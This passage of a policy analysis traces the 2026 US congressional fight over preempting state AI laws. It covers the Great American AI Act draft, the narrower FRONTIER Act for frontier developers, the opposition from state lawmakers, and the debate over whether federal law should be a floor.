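In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and added protections for children and limits on electricity costs. Chilson told the Associated Press that this looked like an attempt to "build a larger tent" (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Blackburn, whose objections had defeated the 2025 version, welcomed the framework but was promoting her own bill.

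On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI, while leaving states free to regulate how AI is used. In exchange, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and submit to an independent audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

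The draft's scope was close to Thierer's fallback position of April 2025, that Congress should at least stop states from regulating frontier models. This is weak evidence of his influence, because the 2025 defeat had shown that laws on deepfakes and child safety were popular, and leaving them alone was the obvious concession. The federal duties were also the sort of new rules that his learning period would have delayed.

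House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. California's SB 53 already requires transparency and incident reports, but not audits.

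Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would make federal law a floor, so states could keep any law that is more protective. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December. Trahan may go ahead without him.

The two sides now disagree less about whether Congress should act than about what should happen to stricter state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave companies with fewer differences to complain about. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies needed one consistent standard. A federal floor,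 which would let states set stricter rules, would not guarantee one. Companies would have to meet the federal rules and then check every state for stricter ones, which is much the same patchwork that Thierer proposed the learning period to prevent.
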